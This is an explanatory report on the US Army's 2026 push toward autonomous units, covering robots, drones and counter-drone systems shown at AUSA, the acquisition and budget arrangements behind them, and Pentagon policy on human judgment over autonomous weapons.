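Companies worried about their intellectual property. Zach Kramer of Anduril said the Army was asking only for a common way to exchange data, and that a company's secrets could stay inside its radar or weapon. That is right in principle, but an interface can still reveal a good deal, such as how often a radar updates or how many targets it can follow. Capt. Alexander Crosby, who helped run the event, said the openness was "uncomfortable for some". DefenseScoop asked how the Army would stop companies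 from taking ideas from each other, and got no answer by its deadline.

Lasting contract rights may matter most. The companies at Fort Carson signed a statement supporting the Army's integration efforts and agreeing to take part in the sprint at no cost. The passages that DefenseScoop published do not require them to keep an interface open for ten years or to document the next version. Miller said there was "no stick, it was all carrot", but he had also warned that companies with closed interfaces would not be able to join the Army's system, which sounds like a penalty.

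Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition, said that future contracts would require documented APIs. The Army could enforce that requirement, but it would do less for equipment already in service, because the makers could ask for money to change old terms. A contract clause would also bind companies regardless of who was secretary. Driscoll had enough personal influence to bring rival companies to Colorado within days, but by October he was no longer secretary.

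## Which drones and robots did companies show at the exhibition?

Cazalet (2026) reported in *AUSA 2026* for Warsight that small drones were the most common hardware at the AUSA exhibition and that wheeled robots with flat cargo decks probably came next. In *AUSA 2026* for Army Technology, Thomas (2026) found less heavy armour and more light four-wheel-drive vehicles and small attack drones. Several companies also brought counter-drone radars and weapons.

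Most of these products use software for part of a job and leave the rest to a soldier. For example, a radar may distinguish drones from birds, but a soldier decides whether to shoot. Almost all the published range and payload figures come from the manufacturers, and a machine can look finished at an exhibition long before it works in field conditions.

### Robots with flat decks

People at the show called the wheeled robots "skateboards". Most have four driven wheels under a flat deck, with rails for fastening cargo. In principle the deck can carry anything within the vehicle's limits on size, weight and electrical power.

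The Army's previous attempt at an adaptable robot, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, would have run on tracks. Hegseth and Army leaders cancelled the programme in May 2025, largely because of cost, when Textron's Ripsaw M3 was expected to win. Cazalet suspects that cost also explains why the Army now seems to prefer wheels, since tracked vehicles are usually more expensive to buy and maintain. However, wheeled vehicles do worse in deep mud and across trenches.

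After the cancellation, the Army began Project Sustainment, a trial of robot prototypes meant mainly for carrying supplies. Many of the skateboards were there to compete for it, and they were so new that several makers had not named them. AM General, which builds the Humvee, calls its entry "UGV", for uncrewed ground vehicle.

AM General's robot is a Humvee chassis with a deck in place of the cab and seats. The deck has room for four NATO pallets, each 1.2 metres by 1 metre. The company has shown three versions in 2026:

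- A supply version has a remote-controlled crane. It can also carry a smaller robot, the FireAnt from Swarmbotics AI, and put it down closer to the enemy.
- A counter-drone version has a turret with a 30 mm cannon, four Stinger missiles and eight guided 70 mm rockets.
- A drone carrier, new at AUSA, has a launcher called Nest from the drone company XTEND, loaded with XTEND's Scorpio 1000 drones.

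Moog makes the turret on the counter-drone version and also supplies turrets for the Army's Stryker air defence vehicles. A Stryker gunner sits a metre or two from the turret and controls it by cable, but commands to a robot would have to travel by radio, which can be jammed.

Shatiel Edwards, AM General's chief growth officer, told Cazalet that the idea was to use "something that the army already has in their inventory". This is a sensible way to keep costs down, since Army mechanics know the Humvee and depots hold its parts. AM General is also looking at converting old Humvees, of which the Army owns tens of thousands.

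But a Humvee is a big vehicle designed to carry a crew. A robot designed without room for a crew can be lower and smaller, which makes it harder for an enemy drone to find. To convert an old Humvee, a mechanic also has to fit motors to the steering, brakes and gears so that a computer can control them. For now, AM General has a vehicle to display and a proposal to build more, but the Army has not ordered any under the proposal that Cazalet describes.

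Other companies showed similar vehicles. Shephard's *AUSA 2026* (2026) lists GM Defense's robot version of the Silverado pickup and two uncrewed trucks from Oshkosh. American Rheinmetall brought the Muskox, which is competing for Project Sustainment. Shephard's reporter, Damian Kemp, saw the number of such vehicles as a sign that industry believes in a market "despite the limited number of concrete opportunities".

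That doubt is more about whether the Army will order the robots than about engineering, and it helps explain why so many of them began as ordinary trucks. If the Army never buys the robot version of a pickup, a company that already sells the pickup loses little, while a company that designs a robot from scratch could lose years of work.

Demand is also split among several American programmes. Shephard's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* covers several of them, including a medium-lift carrier, fuel distribution and the Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability (EABC). One flat-decked vehicle might serve all of them with different equipment on top, but much of the saving disappears if each programme requires its own vehicle.

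### The software that drives them

Hypercraft showed its Razorback ground vehicle with Forterra's AutoDrive software installed, the first time the two had appeared together in public. *Forterra partners with Hypercraft on autonomous vehicle for high-risk missions* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the vehicle has 300 horsepower and a range of 500 miles (about 800 kilometres), and can supply up to 38 kilowatts of electricity to other equipment. The article gives the payload as "4,0000 volumes", possibly a misprint for 4,000 pounds.

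Radars, jammers and radios all need power. A vehicle that can supply 38 kilowatts, roughly what 30 American homes use on average, could run a small radar and recharge drones without towing a generator.

Self-driving kits for military vehicles generally use cameras, laser scanners or radar to measure the ground ahead. A computer marks what the vehicle cannot cross, picks a path towards the destination a soldier has set, and sends commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. The kit repeats these steps many times a second because the view changes as the vehicle moves. The soldier takes over if the software gets stuck.

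Scott Sanders, Forterra's chief growth officer, said the Razorback could carry "a wide variety of weapons systems without modification". That may be true of its power supply and deck, but a weapon also needs a secure firing link and a safety approval, which take longer to obtain than mounting hardware.

Forterra has better evidence than most exhibitors that its software works outside a test range. AutoDrive is on more than 200 vehicles in active service, according to Ceder, and company spokesperson Kelsey Szablowski said Forterra had completed 88 missions to evacuate wounded Ukrainian soldiers from the front. That would be impressive, because Russian drones target vehicles on those routes.

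The figure does not include how many trips failed or how much of the driving a person did by remote control. It is also evidence about Forterra rather than the Razorback, which the companies had only just introduced.

### Attack drones and what launches them

Some of the new drone products at the show were launchers. A small drone has a short flight time, and the soldier who launches it has to be fairly close to the enemy. AM General's robot, fitted with XTEND's Nest launcher, can drive a load of drones forward, which saves flight time and lets their operators stay behind.

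Launching drones from a robot adds a second radio link to keep open. If the drones' signals pass through the robot, jamming the robot cuts off the drones too. Someone must also go out to refill the launcher, or the robot must return to reload.

General Dynamics Land Systems' PERCH 2.0 launcher lets crewed Abrams tanks and Stryker vehicles launch the Switchblade 300, according to *General Dynamics showcases Wolf XM30, new counter-drone systems at AUSA* (Oliverio, 2026). The Switchblade is a loitering munition, an attack drone that can circle while its operator looks for a target. It keeps itself in the air and can follow a target once the operator has chosen it, and the operator can call off the attack. A tank crew could use PERCH to find and hit a target behind a hill without driving over the top.

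Oliverio describes this as part of an Army effort to test ways of putting such weapons under armour. It is a modest use of autonomy that will probably reach soldiers early, because the Switchblade 300 is already in service, the tanks have crews, and the Army doesn't need to create a new kind of unit first.

General Dynamics also showed a one-eighth scale model of the Wolf XM30, a crewed vehicle that may replace the Army's Bradley. The company had delivered a full-size prototype to the Army in August, and its rival, American Rheinmetall, delivered its own in September. Some of the robots shown at full size were further from an Army contract than the Wolf.

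The Jerusalem Post's *UVision moves beyond loitering munitions with sensor-to-strike network* reports that UVision, an Israeli maker of loitering munitions, introduced new launchers and links between its weapons and the surveillance aircraft that find targets. These links could save the minutes an operator spends searching with the attack drone itself. They would also have to work with the Army's own command-and-control software, or the Army would be buying another closed system of the kind that led to Operation Jailbreak.

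Red Cat showed new air and sea systems, according to a headline in Defense News' *AUSA Archives*. The Army chose the company's Black Widow as a short-range reconnaissance drone in 2024.

Some of the exhibits most useful to an autonomous unit were components. Israel National News' *Israel showcases combat-proven defense technology at major US exhibition* (2026) describes a pavilion with 19 companies. Their products included hybrid engines to keep drones in the air longer, flexible solar panels, thermal cameras that use AI to see through smoke and fog, and anti-jamming protection for GPS, which soldiers can update in the field within minutes.

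Soldiers had trouble with jamming and electrical power in the Army's earlier trials. A better camera or antenna attracts less attention than a new robot but might do more to improve the robots the Army already has. The Israeli defence ministry, which was there to help its exporters sell their products, describes those products as "combat-proven".

### Radars for small drones

At the show, Teledyne FLIR Defense launched the Ranger R10-3DX, a compact radar for finding small drones. The company's announcement, published by RF Globalnet as *Teledyne FLIR Defense Launches Ranger R10-3DX Compact Mid-Range Counter-Drone Radar* (2026), gives ranges of more than 3 kilometres for very small drones, 6 kilometres for a person on foot and 12 kilometres for a light vehicle. FW-MAG's *AUSA 2026* (2026) gives 14 kilometres for vehicles, perhaps because that figure is for larger ones.

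One panel covers a quarter of the horizon, so an all-round view takes four. The radar steers its beam electronically rather than by turning. Its software classifies each target as a drone, aircraft, bird, pedestrian or vehicle, which saves the operator from tracking birds by mistake. This classification is the autonomous part of the product, which does not choose or fire weapons.

The gap between 3 and 12 kilometres comes from the physics of radar. The signal spreads out on its way to the target, and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the strength of the echo falls with the fourth power of distance. If all else is equal, a target that the radar can detect from four times as far away must reflect

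4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 times as much of the signal.

A small plastic drone reflects very little radar energy. Doubling the Ranger's range against such a drone would take 16 times the power, or an equivalent gain from a bigger antenna or better processing.

At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone would cover the last 3 kilometres in 108 seconds. In that time, the software has to classify it, a soldier has to decide what to do, and a weapon has to turn and fire. A company executive told FW-MAG that the Ranger radar was designed with swarms in mind and could track more than 500 targets at once. The 108 seconds are enough to deal with one drone, but no soldier could judge 500 targets one by one in that time. FW-MAG reports that the radar will be available in the first quarter of 2027.

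Echodyne's MESA radars are further along. On 30 September the company announced a contract that lets US military units order them through the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. The government may order up to $250 million worth over up to 36 months, but it is not obliged to order that much. The radars update a target's position ten times a second, which is accurate enough to help aim a gun because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour moves less than 3 metres between updates.

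Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) had announced three new systems for the show. One of them, POINT@AIR, puts a radar on a tethered balloon. It can track and prioritize targets in the air, at sea and on land at the same time, according to Israel National News' *Israeli Aerospace Industries to unveil new radar system at US defense exhibition* (2026). The radar comes from IAI's existing ELM-2083 family, and IAI says the new version is smaller and easier to move. *Point@Air* (Stavrou, 2026) reports that IAI designed the system to stay in the air for up to 30 days.

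Height helps because the curve of the Earth hides low-flying drones. Over flat ground, the greatest distance in kilometres at which a radar can see a target is about

4.1 × (√radar height + √target height),

with both heights in metres. For a drone at 50 metres, a radar on a 10-metre mast can see about 42 kilometres. The same radar on a balloon at 300 metres, a height picked only for this example, can see about 100 kilometres. In hilly country the advantage is usually larger, because the balloon can look over the nearest ridge. The radar also needs enough power to detect a small drone that far away, and often it will not have it.

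A balloon is easy for an enemy to see and stays in one place while it is up. Weather is also a risk. In 2015 an Army radar balloon broke loose in Maryland and drifted into Pennsylvania, trailing a cable that damaged power lines. POINT@AIR is much smaller, so it should do less harm if it escapes, but the Army has reason to ask how it handles wind before asking about its range.

### Weapons against drones

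L3Harris's VAMPIRE was the most established counter-drone weapon at the show. A soldier finds the drone with a camera and holds a laser on it, and a small guided rocket follows the reflected light. Software helps with tracking, but the soldier aims and fires.

Ukraine already has VAMPIRE. The US Army has ordered 35 systems for $106 million, or about $3 million each, although the total may include spare parts and training. L3Harris told reporters at AUSA that it had delivered 12 in September and would deliver more each month until December. FW-MAG also reports a foreign order for systems on pickup trucks, worth five times as much as the US order, or about $530 million.

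IAI's HawkGuard uses interceptor drones that carry no explosives and destroy other drones by flying into them, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI DRONE DEFENSE* (2026). Soldiers near the collision are at risk from falling debris but not from an interceptor's warhead, which is an advantage when a drone is attacking their own camp. But a near miss does nothing without a warhead, so the interceptor has to steer very precisely in the last seconds. Software almost certainly controls this steering, because a human pilot would be too slow.

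Israel National News' *IAI unveils new drone interception system* (2026) calls HawkGuard an "active protection system", a term armies normally use for equipment that shoots down missiles just before they reach a tank. Such equipment often fires automatically because nobody has time to approve the shot. IAI says it made HawkGuard to protect troops and strategic sites, where a soldier would often have longer to approve a launch.

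The third IAI system may be the hypersonic interceptor that Elmas (2026), in *An interceptor and an advanced radar*, lists among the new Israeli products. But the interceptor at AUSA could equally be from Rafael, another Israeli company, which has been developing one since at least 2023. Either way, it would be meant for very fast missiles and would be far too expensive to fire at small drones.

Companies at the Israeli pavilion also offered nets for catching drones. Oliverio lists two more counter-drone products from General Dynamics. One of them, the F600 Leonidas, uses microwaves to disable a drone's electronics. A microwave beam can affect several drones at once and needs no ammunition, but it has a short range and can also disrupt friendly electronics.

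Exhibitors knew that the Army wanted different makers' equipment to exchange data. L3Harris, which took part in Operation Jailbreak, said its products could join the Army's data layer "almost in a plug-and-play fashion". Teledyne said the Ranger was easy to integrate. These are sellers' claims, and FW-MAG notes that tests and demonstrations of combined systems are continuing.

### The contest for a new interceptor

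The Army uses a different weapon, the Indirect Fire Protection Capability (IFPC), against cruise missiles and large attack drones heading for targets such as airfields. IFPC is a ground launcher that fires the AIM-9X Sidewinder, a missile originally made for fighter aircraft. The Army wants a new interceptor for it, and an Army general at the conference described a "shoot-off" for additional makers, in which companies would compete with live missiles.

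In a shoot-off, competitors fire at similar targets under similar conditions, so the Army can compare their hits instead of their marketing claims. Cost and production speed matter nearly as much. Suppose, using invented prices, that an enemy sends 100 drones that cost $35,000 each, and the defenders fire one missile at each drone. At $400,000 a missile, the defence costs $40 million against a $3.5 million attack, even if every missile hits. With $100,000 interceptors, the defence would cost $10 million. The Army might therefore accept a slightly worse missile if it could buy four times as many.

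An IFPC interceptor is autonomous for only a few seconds. A soldier authorises the launch, and the missile's sensor then guides it to the target. The contest is therefore mostly about cost, rocket motors and factories, and has less to do with the autonomous units than the conference coverage might suggest.

### How the exhibits compare with the Army's list

The exhibits can be compared only roughly with the units LaNeve ordered, because reporters write more about new products than old ones. Companies seemed to have the most to offer for carrying supplies on land and defending against drones. Neither is among LaNeve's six kinds of unit, although Army officials mentioned both logistics and protection when describing what FASCOM would create.

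This is largely because companies had built their exhibits before LaNeve gave his order, to meet needs they already knew about, such as Project Sustainment and the urgent demand for drone defence. The 2027 exhibition will be a better test of whether industry has responded to the new units.

Companies showed plenty of attack drones and launchers for the fires unit, but most of the drones are short-range weapons, more useful to a battalion than to a corps that wants to hit targets far behind the front. The two Oshkosh trucks may be more relevant, since Oshkosh also builds the vehicle for ROGUE Fires, the Marine Corps' uncrewed missile launcher.

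A surveillance unit could also have chosen from many small drones, as well as IAI's balloon, which can watch one area for weeks. Fewer products were designed specifically for breaching, but a flat-decked robot could carry a line charge or a smoke generator, and Forterra already has a contract to build a breaching prototype. The Israeli pavilion had drones and robots that can detect explosives from a distance.

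Armoured reconnaissance looks like the weakest match. The skateboards are light wheeled carriers, and a robot that scouts for enemy tanks needs to cross rough ground and survive at least some hits. The Ripsaw M3 was better suited to that job, but the Army cancelled its programme. LaNeve's order may require the Army to pay for a kind of robot it decided was too expensive 17 months earlier.

Uncrewed boats and helicopters also had little coverage. Red Cat's new maritime systems are a start, but a boat that scouts well may not be able to carry pallets between islands. Steadicopter, which makes uncrewed helicopters, was one of the 19 companies in the Israeli pavilion. Flying one of its helicopters beside a crewed Army helicopter would require a control link in the cockpit and extensive safety testing.

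The table arranges the main systems by how much the software does. Where makers have not described the soldier's role in detail, the entry is based on how similar equipment works.

| System | Task | What the software does | What a soldier does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM General UGV | Carry supplies, weapons or drones | Driving, depending on the kit fitted | Works the crane or gun remotely | Proposal, with a vehicle on display |
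| Razorback with AutoDrive | Carry cargo or weapons | Plans a path and drives | Sets the destination, takes over if needed | New vehicle; software in service |
| Muskox | Carry supplies | Some or all of the driving | Directs and supervises | Candidate for Project Sustainment |
| Nest with Scorpio 1000 | Launch drones from a robot | Helps to launch and fly them | Directs the drones | New version on display |
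| PERCH 2.0 with Switchblade 300 | Attack from inside a vehicle | Flies, follows a chosen target | Chooses the target, can call off the attack | Launcher under test; munition in service |
| Ranger R10-3DX | Find drones | Detects, tracks and classifies | Decides on a response | Available from early 2027 |
| MESA | Find drones | Detects and tracks | Decides on a response | Contract for orders up to $250 million |
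| POINT@AIR | Watch from a balloon | Tracks targets and ranks threats | Decides on a response | Newly unveiled |
| HawkGuard | Ram drones | Guides the interceptor | Probably approves the launch | Newly unveiled |
| VAMPIRE | Shoot down drones with rockets | Helps with tracking | Aims and fires | In delivery to the Army |
| New IFPC interceptor | Shoot down missiles and large drones | Guides the missile after launch | Authorises the launch | Competition |

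## How will the Army buy and pay for the machines?

Many companies at the exhibition had built robots before the Army had ordered any. Whether the Army buys them depends partly on a new purchasing office, whose creation acting Army Secretary Telle ordered on 1 October, and partly on Congress. Fiscal 2027 began that day under a temporary spending law that bars the Pentagon from starting production of anything new.

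### One office in charge

Telle's memo calls for a Portfolio Acquisition Executive (PAE) for Autonomy. A PAE oversees a group of related weapons programmes. Scanlon reports that this one, which would be the Army's seventh, would have single authority over buying its priority autonomous systems. In late 2025 the Army merged 12 buying offices into six portfolios, which officials expected to speed up purchases by 30 to 50 per cent, according to Smith (2026), in *Army Realigns Autonomy Office in Acquisition Reshuffle*. Neither Scanlon nor Demarest names anyone for the new post.

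The Army already had an office for much of this work. It opened Capability Program Executive (CPE) Mission Autonomy at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, on 27 February 2026 under Brig. Gen. Anthony Gibbs. A CPE is one level below a PAE. Gibbs's staff develop robots and the software that connects them, and run the competitions in which companies offer their products.

Gibbs's office first answered to the PAE for Maneuver Air, which mainly handles aircraft. In May the Army decided to move it to the PAE for Layered Protection and Integration, which an Army spokesperson said was a better place for work that cuts across the portfolios. Moving Gibbs again, to the PAE for Autonomy, would be the natural next step and would give him his third parent organisation in about a year, but the Army has not said it will do this. If he stays where he is, two portfolios will have a claim on the same robots, which would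 largely defeat the purpose of a "single authority".

The old arrangement separated air robots from ground robots. Even a well-organized merger would leave a division somewhere, possibly between robots and everything else the Army buys. An uncrewed missile launcher fires the same missiles as a crewed one, and an uncrewed helicopter has to fly beside a crewed one. If different executives buy the robot and its crewed partner, they will have to agree on radios, spare parts and delivery dates.

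### What was wrong with the old arrangement

Two offices bought ground robots, two others bought drones, and several more bought command-and-control software, Inside Unmanned Systems reported. Each wrote detailed requirements for its own machine. "What's missing in all of that is the integration rules," Gibbs said at a trade show in Detroit. A unit could therefore receive a drone and a ground robot that both met their specifications and still need a separate operator and controller for each.

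Gibbs wants to buy equipment through what he calls "acquisition in reverse". Traditionally, Army officials decide what they need, turn it into hundreds of technical requirements, and then ask companies to meet them. Gibbs's office instead describes a problem soldiers face and asks companies for a complete solution. At the same time, its staff write the formal requirements with the soldiers who would use the equipment.

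For the breaching project, the office described what a breaching team has to do and let companies propose vehicles, explosives and software together. Under the old method, the Army might have specified that a vehicle must climb a 15-inch step at a certain speed. It is harder to write a fair test for "a package that gets a brigade through a minefield" than for a 15-inch step, and doing so depends largely on whether the office and the units agree in advance on what counts as success.

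Supply is a simpler case. Gibbs's office has divided delivery into three stages. A self-driving heavy truck brings supplies forward, a smaller vehicle distributes them, and small robots carry ammunition or medical supplies to the troops at the front. The three purchases are separate, but the officials in charge planned them together, so the machines should be able to share software.

The office has paired its teams with the 1st Cavalry Division for breaching and reconnaissance, the 4th Infantry Division for fires, and the 25th Infantry Division for supply and protection. This gives the engineers regular access to soldiers who can tell them what breaks. But the arrangement fits awkwardly with LaNeve's order, because he wants units for a corps and all three partners are divisions.

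### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

The Army's most expensive recent lesson was the Robotic Combat Vehicle. It was meant to drive ahead of crewed tanks, find the enemy and take the first shots, while soldiers controlled it from a vehicle behind. Army planners originally wanted light, medium and heavy versions. In 2023 they chose four companies to build prototypes and hoped to have the robots in units by 2028. Army leaders cancelled the programme in May 2025, before any unit received one.

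Cost was one reason. The other, Gibbs said, was that the robot was unlikely to survive small attack drones, so the Army turned to attritable machines, which he called "trivial mass".

Suppose, using invented prices, that a sturdy robot costs $3 million, a simple one costs $150,000, and an enemy needs four $1,000 drones to destroy either. Losing the sturdy robot costs the Army 750 times what the enemy spent, and losing the simple one still costs about 37 times as much as the drones. But for the price of one sturdy robot, the Army can send 20 simple ones, and if it loses ten, the other ten can finish the job.

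But 20 robots also need 20 radio links, 20 sets of batteries or fuel, and many more operators unless a few soldiers can control them all. That helps explain why Gibbs puts the common control system ahead of the vehicles.

Someone in the Detroit audience who had worked on Army robots for years asked Gibbs, "Is this just another reset?" The question was fair because, before the Robotic Combat Vehicle, the Army had spent heavily on Future Combat Systems, a family of networked vehicles and robots that it cancelled in 2009. Gibbs answered that the technology and the urgency had changed, and cited the $49 billion of venture capital that went into defence and dual-use technology in 2025, twice the 2023 figure. Private investment reduces the Army's development costs, but investors can withdraw quickly if the Army doesn't buy anything.

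### What the Army has asked for

The Army requested a total of $253 billion for fiscal 2027, according to its *Army budget request aimed at fulfilling War Department priorities*. In the discretionary budget, which Congress votes on each year in the regular spending bills, it wants 28.7 per cent more for procurement and 12.9 per cent more for research. Its *Army unveils FY27 budget request focused on Soldiers and transformation* lists four main investments, none of which is a robot: a new tiltrotor aircraft, a new version of the Abrams tank, defences against small drones, and missile defence.

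The Army does not seem to have published a single total for autonomous and unmanned systems. The clearest related figure, from Breaking Defense's *Here’s how the Army plans to spend nearly $1 billion*, is $994 million for defences against small drones, about 0.4 per cent of the Army's request. Money for robots is probably spread across budget lines for trucks, aircraft, engineer equipment and research, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the Army is paying for what its leaders promise.

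The much larger numbers in the news cover the whole Pentagon. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small team set up in 2025 to speed up purchases of cheap drones, received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and could get up to $54.6 billion in 2027, about 240 times as much. Inside Government Contracts added up all the Pentagon's budget lines for drones and drone defence, which came to about $74 billion. The Army does not control that money, though some of it might buy equipment for soldiers.

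The funding may not arrive, either. The Pentagon's total request is nearly $1.5 trillion, of which $1.1 trillion is discretionary. Most of the rest presumably depends on the uncertain reconciliation bill, which is also supposed to pay for starting AUTOWARCOM.

FASCOM has no published budget. The Pentagon's fiscal 2027 request was public by April, six months before FASCOM existed, so it could not include one. The fiscal 2028 request, normally due in early 2027, is the first regular request that could. It will also have to fund much of the equipment that Telle wants soldiers to have by the end of that fiscal year.

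### What Congress has approved

The 2025 reconciliation law set aside $2.5 billion for small drones across the Pentagon, including just over $1 billion for very small ones that a pilot flies through a video headset, according to a March hearing transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). The speaker who opened the hearing expected 300,000 drones by 2027. If the $1 billion pays for all of them, each will cost about $3,300. Army units should get a share, but these drones are mainly for squads and battalions and won't carry supplies between islands or breach a minefield.

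The regular bills for 2027 were late. *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans* (McDougal, 2026) reports that three of the four committees that handle the defence budget had released their versions by August. The full Senate Appropriations Committee had still not passed its defence bill that month, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*.

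Congress therefore passed a continuing resolution, a law that keeps the government running at roughly the previous year's funding level. The President signed it on 2 September, and it lasts until 11 December 2026, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress has to pass a full-year bill or another extension by then. Continuing resolutions are routine. GAO (2026), the auditing agency that works for Congress, found that the Defense Department had operated under one in 37 of the last 49 fiscal years.

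Under such a law, the Pentagon can't use its temporary funds to start a new programme or build existing equipment faster. The House version bars "new production of items not funded for production in fiscal year 2026" or earlier (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* also lists new multi-year purchases as prohibited. This restriction especially hurts small companies, because they need multi-year contracts to persuade banks to lend them money for factories.

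These rules affect robots more than tanks because so many of the robots are new. The Army chose its four companies for the breaching prototypes in July, before the fiscal year began, so that work can probably continue. But a unit is due to assess the machines in early 2027, and if Congress is still passing extensions then, the Army could lack the authority to start production, even if it likes the robot.

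A delay could sharply reduce funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for example. For the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December, the group would receive about $45 million at last year's rate, compared with nearly $11 billion at the requested rate.

In 2019 the Army calculated that a long continuing resolution would halt nearly $2 billion of spending on 79 new programmes, according to Defense Daily's *Army Details Potential $8.8. Billion Impact Under Extended Continuing Resolution*. The Army was lobbying Congress at the time and had good reason to make the figure sound bad, but continuing resolutions do generally bar new programmes from starting.

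Army leaders have also asked for more freedom to move money between similar products, because a drone that looks good when officials write the budget may be easy to jam by the time Congress approves it two years later. Congress helped by merging more than a dozen of the Army's budget lines for fiscal 2026, but it refused the wider powers and told the Pentagon not to keep asking, according to Defense Daily's *Appropriators Don’t Grant Army’s Full Agile Funding Push, ‘Discourage’ Future Requests*. This looks like obstruction to the Army, but separate budget lines are one of the few ways Congress can find out what it is paying for.

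### Faster software approval, a race for suppliers and a promise

The Army also announced steps at AUSA that need less money. One of them, Project Gatekeeper, is meant to speed up software approval. Before a company's program can run on an Army network, it needs an "authority to operate", which can take months to get, and some Army offices won't talk to a company that lacks one. Lawrence (2026), in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*, reported that from 23 October companies would be able to submit code to an isolated system, even without a contract, have AI check it for security flaws, and get an answer within minutes. Army officials said the security requirements would stay the same.

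Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, admitted that the Army had done "weird janky things" to get new software onto its networks. He argues for Gatekeeper because the code is coming in anyway, and the Army is better off monitoring it as it does.

A month later the project was running but incomplete. On 20 November, Harper (2026) reported in *Army plans to work with OpenAI on Project Gatekeeper* that Chiulli expected to add AI models in the next quarter, starting with OpenAI's. Ordinary scanning tools already catch many flaws, and he didn't want to pay for AI to repeat their work. Only companies whose staff hold a Defense Department identity card could log in. Officials had hoped to open Gatekeeper to others by mid-November, and until they do, the newcomers who need it most can't use it.

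Gatekeeper should help with the software that connects robots to a commander's screen. From what Chiulli has described, it checks whether code is safe for a network. The Army still has to test on a range whether a ten-ton truck stops for a soldier lying in the road.

Telle announced a "manufacturing rodeo" for early 2027, a race between companies that is supposed to reveal weak suppliers. "We're going to stress test the supply chain", he said, and "see where it breaks". *Telle says Army will ‘find the weak links’* (Lawrence, 2026) notes that he gave few details, so it is unclear what the companies will make or who will pay them. The idea is a good one for drones. Producing the 1,000 to 1,500 drones a week that Col. Bell estimated for one brigade depends on suppliers as well as assembly lines, because a factory with plenty of workers can still stop if one supplier runs out of motors.

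Sampson wrote that LaNeve's promise that the Army was "not walking away from modernization" was meant to cover autonomous systems too. The Robotic Combat Vehicle had given industry leaders reason to worry, and a company deciding whether to hire 200 people needs an order with a quantity and a date. On the day LaNeve spoke, the continuing resolution prevented the Army from placing many such orders.

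### Warnings of waste, and the case for speed

In *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, published by The Intercept on 8 October, Turse (2026) argues that AUTOWARCOM's purchasing powers are designed to thwart effective oversight. A former Pentagon official, who spoke anonymously because of his current job, told Turse to "expect a fiasco financially". Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, which monitors government spending, objected to Hegseth's suggestion that troops would test weapons in combat where possible. Murphy expects such testing to waste money and endanger the troops.

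Turse also criticises Project Meridian, a 120-day Pentagon study of future warfare. Its leaders are Elon Musk, Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, the founder of Anduril. Musk and Luckey own large stakes in companies that sell to the military, so they could recommend their own products.

These warnings concern the Pentagon's plans and apply only partly to the Army. Telle left the buying to an assistant secretary, who has to follow the Army's normal rules. Turse's sources were talking about Hegseth's initiatives, and his article appeared five days before LaNeve presented the FASCOM plan.

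However, the conflict of interest extends to the Army. Turse reports that Anduril signed an Army technology deal this year worth up to $20 billion, and much of the work at Fort Carson centred on its Lattice software. The Army also relies on the Pentagon for independent checks. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, warns that the Pentagon has sharply cut department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing harm to civilians. If FASCOM becomes part of AUTOWARCOM, its soldiers could also receive equipment bought under the joint command's looser rules.

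Officials answer that delay is dangerous too. "The pace of war is changing faster than the processes to support it," Hegseth said at Quantico. He wants large numbers of cheap drones so that an enemy has to spend more on defence than the US spends on the attack. In 2025, Driscoll similarly blamed the old buying system's aversion to risk for keeping useful tools from soldiers.

Buying small drones without years of testing makes sense. If the Army buys 500 for $750 each and they turn out to be useless, it has lost $375,000 and learned something. A three-year test programme would cost more, and the drone would be out of date by the time it was approved. This argument weakens as the price rises, and for uncrewed missile launchers or boats, an independent test before a large order is well worth the wait.

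Both sides could cite the Robotic Combat Vehicle. The Army spent years on it and got no robots for its units, which is what Hegseth and Telle complain about. But a faster Army might have bought several hundred of them before it noticed what cheap drones were doing to vehicles in Ukraine.

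## Who decides when an armed autonomous system may fire?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require soldiers to approve every shot. Senior officials must also review most weapons that would choose their own targets. The directive covers the Army's planned autonomous units.

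Parts of the directive's 2023 text may be out of date. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". If a person watches it and can stop an attack in time, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Steering doesn't affect the classification, so a missile that guides itself for its last ten kilometres can still be semi-autonomous.

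The same machine can fall into different categories depending on how soldiers use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision.

The directive does not define "appropriate" levels of judgment. The US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. That is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone over a town. But without a definition, it is hard to prove that a particular design breaks the rule.

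Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy and that the directive did not ban autonomous weapons. Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the revision left the core of the directive unchanged.

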